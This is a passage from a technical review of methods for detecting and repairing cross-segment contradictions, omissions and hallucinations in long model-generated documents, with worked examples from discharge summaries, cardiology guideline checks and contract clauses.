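Comparing all 19,900 pairs of claims can still miss an error that involves three claims, like the three budget requests that exceed the grant limit only when added together. He and colleagues therefore ask a model about larger groups. In their method, QXR, the model is first asked whether all the claims can be true together. If the answer is no, QXR splits the claims and keeps testing parts of the set, alone and in combination, until it finds a group that conflicts as a whole but is consistent if any one claim is removed. The number of questions grows with the size of the conflict, but only slowly with the number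 of claims. Finding a conflict between two of 200 claims takes on the order of 15 questions.

The first question is the weak point, because the search ends if the model wrongly accepts the full set. The tests used sets of about 30 claims, and in one of the two main collections every planted conflict was between two claims. The tests provide little evidence about conflicts among three or more claims that pairwise comparison misses.

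### Linking claims in a graph

A graph can show which claims are related, even when they are far apart in the text. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph-based detector called HRKG-HD.

1. The model that wrote the text answers the same prompt five more times.
2. A language model extracts the facts from all six texts, with details such as dates and places. "Dr. Khan worked in Leeds as a surgeon from 2014" is one fact with two details.
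3. The software makes each fact a point in a graph and connects it to the people, places and details it mentions. Two facts about Dr. Khan are then linked through her, wherever they appear.
4. A neural network combines the numerical representation of each fact with those of its neighbors.
5. The software compares each fact in the original text with matching facts in the other five. If it finds no match, a language model checks the fact by working backwards from it. A low score marks the sentence as a likely hallucination.

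The researchers also created a benchmark, LHD, by having annotators mark the false sentences in articles about 300 subjects. In 60% of its hallucinations, the false fact was at least three steps in the graph from the facts relevant to it, compared with 17% to 32% in four other collections. HRKG-HD reached an F1 of 77.5 on these hallucinations, and the best earlier method reached 67.2. On false facts that did not depend on any others, HRKG-HD only tied with several earlier methods.

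Those three steps measure distance in the graph rather than in the text. The articles averaged 644 tokens, about one page, so the benchmark does not test contradictions between distant sections of a long document. Li and colleagues also measured the steps in the same kind of graph that their detector uses, which may favor the detector. It is hard to explain why replacing the network in step 4 with a simpler one lowered the F1 for whole articles from 66.1 to 48.2, even though the original network was untrained.

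Like SHARS, which checks a model's claims by questioning that model, HRKG-HD relies on disagreement among one model's answers, so it would probably pass both paracetamol prescriptions too. The graph would be more useful for checking the total dose. If the extraction step names the ingredients, both prescriptions connect to the graph's point for paracetamol, and a simple program can add up their doses.

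### A guarantee for claims that depend on each other

Some methods remove doubtful claims from a finished text and offer a statistical guarantee for what remains. Earlier versions of these methods treated each claim separately, which fails when one claim depends on another. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" is justified only if the text keeps the earlier step "p² = 2q²".

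Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore set a stricter standard. A sequence of claims is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question, and an accepted body of knowledge. Their method has four steps:

1. One model splits the answer into claims, and another draws a graph of which claims depend on which.
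2. The software gives each claim a risk score, which is high if the claim rarely appears in five other answers to the same question.
3. It deletes every claim with a score above a threshold, along with every claim that depends on a deleted one.
4. It sets the threshold in advance, using n answers that people have already judged.

If the user tolerates an error rate of α, the remaining text is coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the graphs are also good and every original answer contains an error, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of judged answers. In that case, 99 judged answers and α = 10% give a probability between 90% and 91%. On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met the standard, and filtering kept close to 80% of the original claims.

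This guarantee applies to the whole text, unlike an error rate per segment. But it is an average over many texts, so it does not give the probability that a particular discharge summary is correct, and the error rate could be much higher for patients with complicated records. It also holds only if new texts come from the same population as the judged ones. "Correct" means whatever the human judges accepted. The guarantee does not cover completeness, since an empty text contains no false claims and would satisfy it.

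Rubin-Toles and colleagues also assume that a claim that follows from some correct claims still follows when other correct claims are added. This is reasonable in mathematics, but it fails for the two paracetamol prescriptions, each of which is acceptable only without the other. The lower bound would still hold if the judges rejected summaries with too much paracetamol. But neither prescription has a high risk score by itself, so the software would need a very strict threshold to meet the bound, and it would also delete much of the harmless text.

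Graphs are also hard to build for long prose. When the researchers tried to build them for biographies, the results were nonsensical and some claims depended on each other in a circle. The model that drew the graphs also did poorly on long answers with many claims.

### Training the generator to stay consistent

A developer can train the generator to make fewer contradictions instead of checking for them. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring output more likely.

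For each paragraph, the generator writes eight candidates from the same prefix. Another model scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on three criteria: whether it fits the outline, whether it follows logically from the earlier text and is consistent with it, and whether it addresses the user's question. Training then favors the candidates that score above the average of the eight. The usual method gives the whole document one score, so it penalizes a good paragraph in a bad report along with the rest.

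The table shows scores out of 100 on a benchmark of research reports, for a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.9 |
| One score per document | 36.0 |
| Paragraph scores, all three points | 38.8 |
| Paragraph scores without consistency | 36.0 |
| Paragraph scores without fit to the outline | 36.4 |
| Paragraph scores without relevance | 35.0 |

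Leaving out any one of the three scores, including the one for consistency, removes most or all of the gain. People who ranked the reports also preferred those from the model trained on paragraph scores. In a separate test with a smaller model, dividing reports into six segments worked best, and results were worse with eight or ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that very fine divisions harm the coherence of the whole document.

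None of these scores counts contradictions. The training score combines consistency with logical flow, so a paragraph that reads smoothly may score well despite a conflicting figure. Errors may also snowball. If the prefix contains an error, a paragraph that agrees with it is more consistent with the earlier text than one that gives the correct fact. Training of this kind should therefore also reward agreement with the source material. A verifier is still needed after training, because the generator will still make some mistakes.

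### The final check

A final check reads the complete document after the last segment. For a document of 40 segments, a verifier that rereads the prefix every time makes 820 segment readings, and the final check adds only 40 more, or about 5%.

When that verifier checks the last segment, it has the whole document in its input, but it assesses only whether that segment fits. A final check can cover the document as a whole, including whether it mentions the blood test, whether the daily dose of every ingredient is within its limit, and whether the order of events suggests a false cause.

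Asking a model separate questions is safer than asking it to find problems in general, because models don't list everything they could find in a long text. The final check also needs the source material, because a biography that merges two people can still be coherent.

The final check can start with the promises still open in the commitment record, since each is a possible omission. NSTAgent's 100,000-word stories ended with about nine open promises on average. Its instructions required the model to record promises and mark them as fulfilled, but the model could still finish a story with some open. A hospital could refuse to release a summary until no promises remain open.

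### Choosing which segment to change

Once a check finds a cross-segment error, something has to change, and the finding does not say what. Suppose the discharge summary has ten segments, with the paracetamol tablets in segment 3 and the cold remedy in segment 7. Any of these changes would bring the patient's total down to 4 g a day or less:

| Change | Paracetamol per day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
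| Remove the cold remedy | 4 g | The cold goes untreated. |
| Replace it with a remedy without paracetamol | 4 g | The new product needs its own checks. |
| Halve each dose of the tablets to 500 mg | 4 g | The patient gets less pain relief than the doctor intended. |
| Remove the tablets | 2 g | The patient may be in pain. |
| Add a warning not to take both on the same day | 4 g at most | The patient has to read it and follow it. |

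Simple rules for choosing a correction, such as making the smallest edit, can go wrong. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting professional writing in Chinese, recommends the smallest edit when a text has several valid corrections, for example when a patient's main complaint contradicts the diagnosis. In the discharge summary, the smallest edit changes "1 g" to "500 mg", which silently reduces a treatment that a doctor ordered.

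Another rule is to change the newest commitment first, as Salla and colleagues do. Here that removes or replaces the cold remedy, which is probably the right choice. But this result depends on the order of the sections, not on a medical reason. If the summary had dealt with the cold first, the same rule would have removed the painkiller.

A better rule uses the source of each statement. He and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a penalty for removal, so that the software drops the least reliable or least important claims first. If the patient's record contains an order for the tablets but the generator added the cold remedy on its own, the claim about the tablets should have a high penalty and the claim about the cold remedy a low one. If the record contains orders for both, the summary accurately copies a dangerous plan, so the software should stop and ask a doctor, because any edit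 would be a new medical decision.

When a model chooses in one step which claims to remove, it often removes too many. In a test where He and colleagues asked models to pick the largest consistent subset from about 30 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept on one collection. With QXR, which first finds the conflicting group and then deletes as little as possible, it kept 96%. On an easier collection the advantage was small, and one model did slightly better without QXR.

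### Repairing without causing new errors

The best time to find the conflict is when segment 7 is generated, because no later segment depends on it yet and the generator can simply produce another version. As with the two lease clauses, this works only if the new segment is the wrong one. If the tablets in segment 3 were the mistake, the software could backtrack to that segment, but it would also erase segments 4 to 6, even though they may be correct.

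When the final check finds the conflict, the software can edit segment 3 or 7 directly. But the verifier approved the later segments as continuations of the old text, so those approvals no longer apply. If the software halves the dose in segment 3, a later list of medicines may still show 1 g, and the follow-up plan may still describe the patient as on full-dose paracetamol. Rechecking segments 3 to 10, each with its whole prefix, takes 52 segment readings, almost as many as the 55 for the original document. Rechecking after an edit to segment 7 takes 34. A record of which segments use which facts would reduce this work, as long as the record is complete.

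*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when software corrects one fact and leaves the rest. A model wrote that Fernando da Costa Novaes, a Brazilian ornithologist, was a footballer who played as an attacking midfielder. A correction made without an overall check of his identity produced "a Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder". The new text falsely gives him both careers, and its two halves do not look contradictory.

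The SERC method first checks that the answer is about the right person and starts again if it is not. It then checks the facts in each sentence against the web. When it corrects a basic fact, it also updates any facts in the same sentence that depend on that one. In one biography, it corrected the person's sport from cricket to rugby league and also changed what he was known for from fast bowling to carrying the ball. Finally, it rewrites each sentence from the corrected facts without showing the model the old sentence, so that the old error is less likely to return.

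For an 8-billion-parameter model, SERC raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 60% to 86%, although the average number of claims fell from 24 to 19. It used about 39,500 tokens per biography. Kim and colleagues carry each correction through the text only once, because they found that most dependencies were between closely related facts. That may be true of short biographies, but in a long report the affected passages can be thousands of words apart. SERC also rewrites the sentences in order, so a correction in the tenth sentence cannot change the second.

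Another option is to remove an error and everything that depends on it, then fill the gap. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this with mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly 28% of the time. They deleted doubtful claims from the model's answers and asked it to complete what was left. The error rate fell to 10% when they also deleted the claims that depended on the doubtful ones, but only to 26% when they judged each claim separately and left gaps in the reasoning.

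All of these repairs are meant for text that nobody has read yet. A chatbot that shows each segment as it is written has already told the patient to take the tablets. It has to state the correction openly, for example by writing that the patient should not take the tablets with the cold remedy and that this replaces the earlier advice. Replacing the original sentence on the screen is not enough, because the patient may have read it and closed the window.

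## Clinical documents

A verifier can check a clinical draft against a recording of the visit, the patient's record, a clinical guideline or a drug database, and each exposes different errors.

| Source | Errors it exposes | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | Invented examinations, wrong doses, missing diagnoses | Anything that nobody said aloud or that the microphone missed |
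| Patient record | Wrong history, test results or dates | Mistakes already in the record |
| Guideline | Wrong thresholds, outdated recommendations | Wrong facts about this patient |
| Drug database | Doses above the limit, dangerous combinations | A medicine that the doctor never ordered |

A recording can be useful for checking notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two of three commercial scribes had described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In another consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint, withdrew the suggestion at once and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

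A recording can't be used to check details it didn't capture. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin that the patient urgently needs. Adding video does not eliminate errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors among 2,160 details from simulated medication histories, including a prawn allergy that the scribe recorded as no known allergy.

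### A discharge summary in the loop

Suppose the loop writes a discharge summary in five segments, and the verifier has the patient's record and a drug database.

| Segment | What a local check can settle | What the verifier must read with it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the record contains it | The medicines, which should fit the diagnosis |
| Allergies | Whether the list matches the record | Every medicine and its ingredients |
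| Kidney function | Whether the latest result is correct | The dose of each medicine that the kidneys remove from the body |
| Medicines | Whether each name and dose matches the doctor's order | The other medicines, and the list from before admission |
| Follow-up | Whether the date and clinic are right | Test results still awaited, and medicines that need monitoring or an end date |

A verifier can use the record to check some of these relations one segment at a time. If it receives the record's allergy list with the medicines segment, it can reject penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy without reading the allergy segment. But it has to check whether the medicine is safe for this patient. If it checks only whether the record supports the sentence, it will accept the penicillin if a doctor ordered it.

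The same approach works for kidney function, as long as the verifier uses the latest result. To catch two medicines that conflict only with each other, like the two paracetamol prescriptions, the software has to send the database the full list of medicines so far, with their ingredients, instead of only the newest one.

The order of the segments matters too, because the loop regenerates only the newest one. If allergies and kidney function come before the medicines, a conflict appears in the medicines segment, where a new draft can resolve it. If the medicines came first, the loop would keep rejecting a correct kidney result.

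The follow-up segment is harder to check because its typical error is an omission. The verifier cannot tell from a correct description of one appointment that a blood test is missing, so it needs a list of what the segment must contain. The list comes partly from the record and partly from the medicines segment, since a new medicine may require a blood test.

### Checking answers against cardiology guidelines

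The most detailed study of how clinical checking goes wrong is by Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They used 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. A hundred questions described a patient, with details from published case reports, and the other 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. Their system checks an answer only after it is complete:

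1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims and labels each as a statement about the guideline or about the patient.
3. For each guideline claim, a search program retrieves the five guideline passages closest to it in meaning.
4. GPT-4.1-mini reads these passages and marks the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
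5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The software then splits and checks the new answer, for up to three rounds of correction.

The researchers compared four retrieval designs. The coarse design kept each table whole, while the fine design made every recommendation a separate passage. The other two added filters to the fine design, limiting the search to the right guideline or to the right section of it. Across three runs of each design, the system produced 1,920 final answers.

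The verifier flagged 606 claims as refuted on the first pass, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. Only 284 were genuine errors. Another 235 were correct claims that the verifier misjudged, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Many of the genuine errors were repeats, and a clinician confirmed 59 distinct ones.

| Passages | Search filter | Claims flagged | Genuine errors among them | Distinct errors caught, out of 59 |
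|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | None | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| Fine | None | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
| Fine | Guideline | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
| Fine | Guideline and section | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

Smaller passages exposed a few more errors but also caused more false alarms. Restricting the search to the right section gave the best results, probably because it removed passages that closely matched a claim but concerned other patients or situations. The researchers could specify the right section because they had written each question from it. A doctor's question usually comes without that information, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

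A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors counted as missed may not have been in that run's answer.

Most of the errors were close to correct. Of the 59, 25 were wrong numbers, and 14 gave a recommendation the wrong strength or direction. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain.

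In step 2, the system automatically marked statements about the patient as unverifiable, because a guideline cannot confirm them. An answer that quoted the right dosing rule but misread the patient's kidney result would therefore pass. Applying a guideline to a patient requires reading both kinds of statement together, but the system checks them separately.

### How correction introduces errors

The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier marked as refuted. Of these, 27 had never been wrong. The other 49 were genuine errors:

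| Origin of the error | Claims |
|---|---|
| Original errors that correction failed to fix | 26 |
| Errors that correction introduced | 17 |
| Claims from another edition of the guideline | 3 |
| Other new errors | 3 |

Correction therefore caused 35% of the genuine errors in this count. These errors usually began when the verifier rejected a correct claim. Suppose an answer gives the correct threshold for treating patients with symptoms, but the search returns passages about patients without symptoms, who have a higher threshold. The verifier marks the claim as refuted because the numbers differ. GPT-5.4 then receives the claim, the verifier's reason and an instruction to fix this problem and keep everything else.

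When the verifier refutes a correct claim, the model has no good correction to make. It can replace the correct number with the wrong one, which the verifier accepts, or make the claim vaguer until the verifier stops flagging it. If it keeps the claim, the verifier flags it again until the rounds run out, and the reader sees a correct statement marked as refuted.

Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly rejected, rewriting made 15 wrong and 17 weaker, and left 12 unchanged. Most of the others ended up correct. Of the 59 genuine errors, correction made only four worse or replaced them with different errors. The damage therefore came mainly from the verifier, a weaker model whose verdicts overruled a stronger model's text. The same arrangement made GPT-4o's answers worse in Streaming-VR.

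Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. This figure counts only errors among the claims that the verifier still flagged at the end. To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, a clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

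That comes to about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the verifier accepted, or roughly one for every four answers. The confidence interval runs from one for every 20 answers to one for every two. The share of answers with an error is therefore probably much higher than 1.7%. The verifier flagged 284 errors in the first drafts and, by the same estimate, missed around 450, so it caught only about two in five.

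A second verifier would help somewhat. When GPT-5.4 judged the flagged claims using the same passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly flagged. Requiring both models to agree would therefore prevent about half of the false rejections but lose about a sixth of the genuine errors that GPT-4.1-mini had caught. Disagreement between the models is also a good guide to which claims a person should check. Of the accepted claims in the clinician's sample, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

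The same thing could happen in segment-by-segment generation. If the verifier rejects every correct version of a dose, resampling continues until the generator writes a wrong or vague version that the verifier accepts, and that version becomes part of the prefix. Plain resampling is somewhat safer than correction because the generator doesn't receive the verifier's mistaken reason. For a discharge summary, the software should show a doctor any dose the verifier rejects before a model changes it.

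### Checking against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a finished text against the patient's record. It splits the text into statements, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record for each one, and has a language model label the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. To test it, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements, three to each statement, from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Doctors wrote some of the summaries and a language model wrote the others.

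The best versions of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims in the model-written summaries. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. This comparison slightly favors VeriFact because the final label, usually a majority vote, is less erratic than one person's label.

Most of the agreement concerns statements that the record plainly supports. For claims in model-written summaries that at least one clinician labeled "not supported", the clinicians' agreement was only 34%. Selecting such claims automatically lowers the figure, because when one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%). But a figure this close to 33% suggests that all three clinicians rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the software,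 or a doctor, recognizes the errors that matter.

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, but patient records are often inconsistent. Chung and colleagues mention misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff copy from one note to the next. An old note may support last month's dose while a new one supports today's, so a summary that gives both could pass the check. Showing the judging model when each note was written did not improve its accuracy, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the model made little use of this information.

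### How often model-written notes are wrong

For the study of scribes, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products, which wrote 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated visits or scripts, with no real patients. A model made 12 separate passes over each note, looking for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidates, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of these, 618 survived, which came to about 265 distinct errors because several passes often found the same one.

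At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The figure falls to 24.8% when excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Errors in medicines and allergies were the largest group. One note, for example, recorded a paracetamol dose of one tablet instead of the prescribed two.

These rates depend heavily on the standard of review. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found errors in 28%. The researchers then asked one of the same models whether a reasonable reviewer would want each candidate error corrected, even if it was minor, and the share of notes with an error rose to 97%. In blind tests, one clinician confirmed 20 of 21 surviving findings and another confirmed all 12 in a different sample. But they also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates in their samples, so the tests don't show whether they would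 have recognised a false finding.

Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors labeled 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes omitted important content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the doctors considered 44% of the hallucinations significant. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% would mean that 45% of notes with 40 sentences contained at least one hallucination.

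Results for discharge summaries vary. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, 25 generated summaries in German contained an average of 2.84 mistakes each. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age, which an ordinary program could have calculated from the date of birth. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote which. They rated the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

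Text written by clinicians also contains errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, reviewers reported 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The scribe study had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so its 31.3% figure is not evidence that scribes make notes less accurate.

### What the note leaves out

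In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them. Fox and colleagues report that 18% of these notes had an accidental omission, close to the 15.4% they found in their own study. Searching specifically for omissions finds more. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents software that lists the ten most likely omissions in a finished summary. In 24 of 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays, two clinicians both confirmed at least one omission from the list. But they often disagreed about which omissions mattered. At least one clinician accepted 141 of the 250 suggestions, while both accepted only 71.

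Language models are poor at noticing omissions unless they have a list to work from. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. They tested eight ways of asking a model to judge a note against the transcript, and measured how often the model scored the faulty note below the correct one, counting ties as half. The rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Guessing would give 50%.

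The researchers suggest that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. For example, if the medicines list omits an allergy warning that an earlier paragraph mentions, the check finds the warning and passes the note.

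Such a list could supply the open promises in the loop's commitment record if the software first assigned each fact to the section that must contain it.

### Contradictions inside a note

In their study of scribes, Fox and colleagues counted contradictions within a note as a separate category. The search produced 341 possible contradictions, and 26 remained after the attempt to refute them. Those 26 were about 4% of all the findings that remained. These figures count findings rather than distinct errors, and the study does not report how many notes contained a contradiction.

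The category probably misses some contradictions. One note attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, contradicting its own history section, but the researchers grouped this with errors about family members. The error is also local, because the recording alone shows that the sentence about the mother is wrong. A count of contradictions therefore mixes local errors like this one with true cross-segment errors.

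Conflicting medications appear in generated text. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), two physicians each reviewed 20 artificial discharge summaries, and one listed conflicting medications as a recurring problem but gave no rate. None of these studies measures how often a note contains two prescriptions that are safe separately but not together.

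### What clinicians catch

Scribe companies and hospitals rely on the clinician who signs the note to find its errors. The most direct evidence on how well this works is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues summarise. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. They missed omissions and false statements at similar rates. The rate for signed notes could differ, because messages are shorter than discharge summaries and physicians may read a note about their own consultation more carefully.

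In a 2026 preprint that Fox and colleagues also cite, a scribe company used an automated reviewer and found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2%. The gap could reflect errors that clinicians missed, disagreement about what counts as an error, or both.

Reports from daily use show which errors clinicians notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians reported missing or confusing information in summaries of their patients' records more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe". In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, some of them about medicines and allergies. Neither result is an error rate, and reports like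 these omit errors that nobody noticed.

### Before the next segment or after the draft

Nearly all of these systems check a text only when it is complete.

| System | Source it checks against | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues' system | Cardiology guidelines | After the whole answer, and again after each rewrite |
| VeriFact | Patient record | After the draft |
| The review procedure in *One note in three* | Transcript | After the draft |
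| The fact lists in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Transcript | After the draft |
| *OmitEHR* | Patient record | After the draft |

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes the closest thing to a clinical process verifier. The researchers divided clinical notes into steps, had a language model insert errors into good notes, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score each step. These scores could be used in the loop, but their stated purpose is to verify notes that a model has already written.

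None of these studies is known to have tested a verifier that acts before the generator writes the next segment of a clinical document. The evidence for doing so comes from other kinds of text. The benefit may be small when the generator copies most facts from a record, since a wrong allergy in one section need not lead to a wrong date in another. It is probably larger where later sections depend on earlier ones, as when a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong medicines and follow-up.

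### Errors and harm

An error in a draft harms a patient only if the clinician misses it, somebody acts on it, and the action makes the patient worse off. The studies count errors in drafts and offer some evidence about what clinicians miss, but they do not measure whether anyone acts on the missed errors or whether doing so harms patients.

The severity ratings in these studies are predictions, since none of the studies followed patients to find out whether an error in a note had hurt anyone. In the scribe study, a model using a written scale rated 476 of the 617 graded findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or safety. The physicians who reviewed their own 356 notes rated how much harm an error might cause if nobody corrected it.

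## Contracts and court filings

A verifier can compare most of a clinical note with the patient's record. A contract creates new obligations, so there is little besides the client's instructions to check a clause against. Its worst errors therefore tend to be in how the clauses fit together. A court filing such as a brief, which is a written argument for a judge, is closer to a clinical note because a verifier can look up the authorities it relies on, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions.

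### Five checks

| Question | What the verifier needs besides the newest segment | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited authority exist? | A database of decisions and statutes | Local |
| Does it support the point? | The text of the authority, at the cited page | Local |
| Is it still good law? | Later decisions and amendments | Local |
| Are defined terms and cross-references consistent? | The definitions and every segment that uses them | Mostly cross-segment |
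| Can the parties perform all the clauses? | Every clause on the subject, with its definitions | Cross-segment |

The verifier can answer the first question with a lookup, but has to read the decision to answer the second. The third is harder because the text of a decision cannot show that a later court overruled it. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that lawyers rely on commercial services whose legal editors track how later decisions treat each case. The answer can also change after the verifier approves a segment, so somebody has to repeat this check just before the lawyer files the brief.

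A citation can depend on another segment. American lawyers write "Id." to refer to the authority they cited immediately before. If the software later inserts a sentence citing a different case just before "Id.", the "Id." refers to the wrong case, even though the segment containing it hasn't changed.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) lists errors in terminology that also occur in contracts. A text may use a term in a sense that differs from its definition, or use two terms for one concept. A verifier that sees all the text so far can notice either error as soon as the second passage appears. The list also includes undefined terms and defined terms that are never used. The verifier can't confirm these or other omissions until the text ends. Similarly, if clause 9 refers to clause 22 before clause 22 is written, the verifier can't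 confirm that the reference is broken until the end. An ordinary program can keep a list of such open references and check it then.

### A cap, an exception and a definition

Suppose a supplier hosts a customer's order system, and their contract contains these three clauses:

- **Clause 2.** "Data breach" means any event in which an outsider gains access to the customer's data or the customer loses access to it.
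- **Clause 9.** The supplier pays at most £500,000 for losses from downtime.
- **Clause 14.** The limit in clause 9 does not apply to data breaches.

The system then fails for two days, and the customer loses access to its data and £2 million in orders. Losing access counts as a data breach under clause 2, even though nobody stole any data, so clause 14 removes the £500,000 limit in clause 9 and the supplier owes the full £2 million. If downtime always cuts the customer off from its data, the limit never applies.

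A verifier that compares the clauses in pairs will not find this:

| Clauses compared | What a reader would conclude | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 14 | Downtime has a limit. Data breaches, which usually means stolen or leaked data, do not. | £500,000 |
| 2 and 9 | Downtime is a kind of data breach, and it has a limit. | £500,000 |
| 2 and 14 | Losing access counts as a data breach, and some limit does not apply to it. | £2 million |
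| All three | The limit on downtime never applies to downtime. | £2 million |

Any two of these clauses could appear in a sound contract. Clauses 9 and 14 work with a narrower definition in clause 2, and clauses 2 and 9 work without the exception in clause 14. Clauses 2 and 14 work if the limit in clause 9 also covers other losses, such as those from late delivery. The limit has no effect only when all three clauses appear together.

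Comparing larger groups would find the problem, but a contract with 60 clauses has 34,220 groups of three, and even comparing its 1,770 pairs is slow. It is faster to replace each defined term with its definition and then compare pairs. Clause 14 then states that the limit does not apply when the customer loses access to its data, and comparing it with clause 9 is enough to find the conflict. This works when one of the three clauses is a definition, but not when three separate obligations conflict only as a group.

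A logic solver can check groups of clauses of any size, and *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) applies one to a purchase agreement. But a solver would find no contradiction in the hosting contract, because the three clauses give a clear answer of £2 million. It would report them only if somebody added a requirement from the supplier's instructions to its lawyer, that the supplier never pays more than £500,000 for downtime.

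In segment-by-segment generation, a verifier that checks only the newest clause would pass all three. One that checks the whole prefix could flag the problem when clause 14 is generated, and the generator could then write a narrower exception for leaked data. If the definitions came in a schedule at the end, the problem would not appear until the schedule was generated.

### Errors planted in financial documents and contracts

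He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, measured how well models find conflicting clauses, among other errors. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 Chinese documents of nine kinds, including insurance contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 planted errors. The researchers made them in four steps:

1. They divided each document into fragments. For wrong legal references and errors of general knowledge, a fragment was a chapter. For most errors of reasoning, they joined neighboring paragraphs that shared figures or terms. To make the test harder, they also joined some paragraphs from distant parts of the document, such as the first and the last.
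2. GPT-4o wrote an error into the fragment, following examples from financial experts.
3. GPT-4o then reviewed the altered fragment with the text around it, to filter out errors that did not suit the context.
4. Experts removed the unsuitable errors that remained, such as sentences that were in fact correct.

A tested model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the right type of error. The table gives F1 scores for five of the 15 types.

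| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | 31 April | 58.4 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| Wrong legal reference | A definition of medical insurance cites rules on government investment. | 37.4 | 37.1 | 24.1 |
| Contradictory times | Bids open the day before the deadline for submitting them. | 52.3 | 46.1 | 57.4 |
| Inconsistent figures | The tax rate is 6% in one place and 8% in another. | 16.4 | 20.0 | 14.4 |
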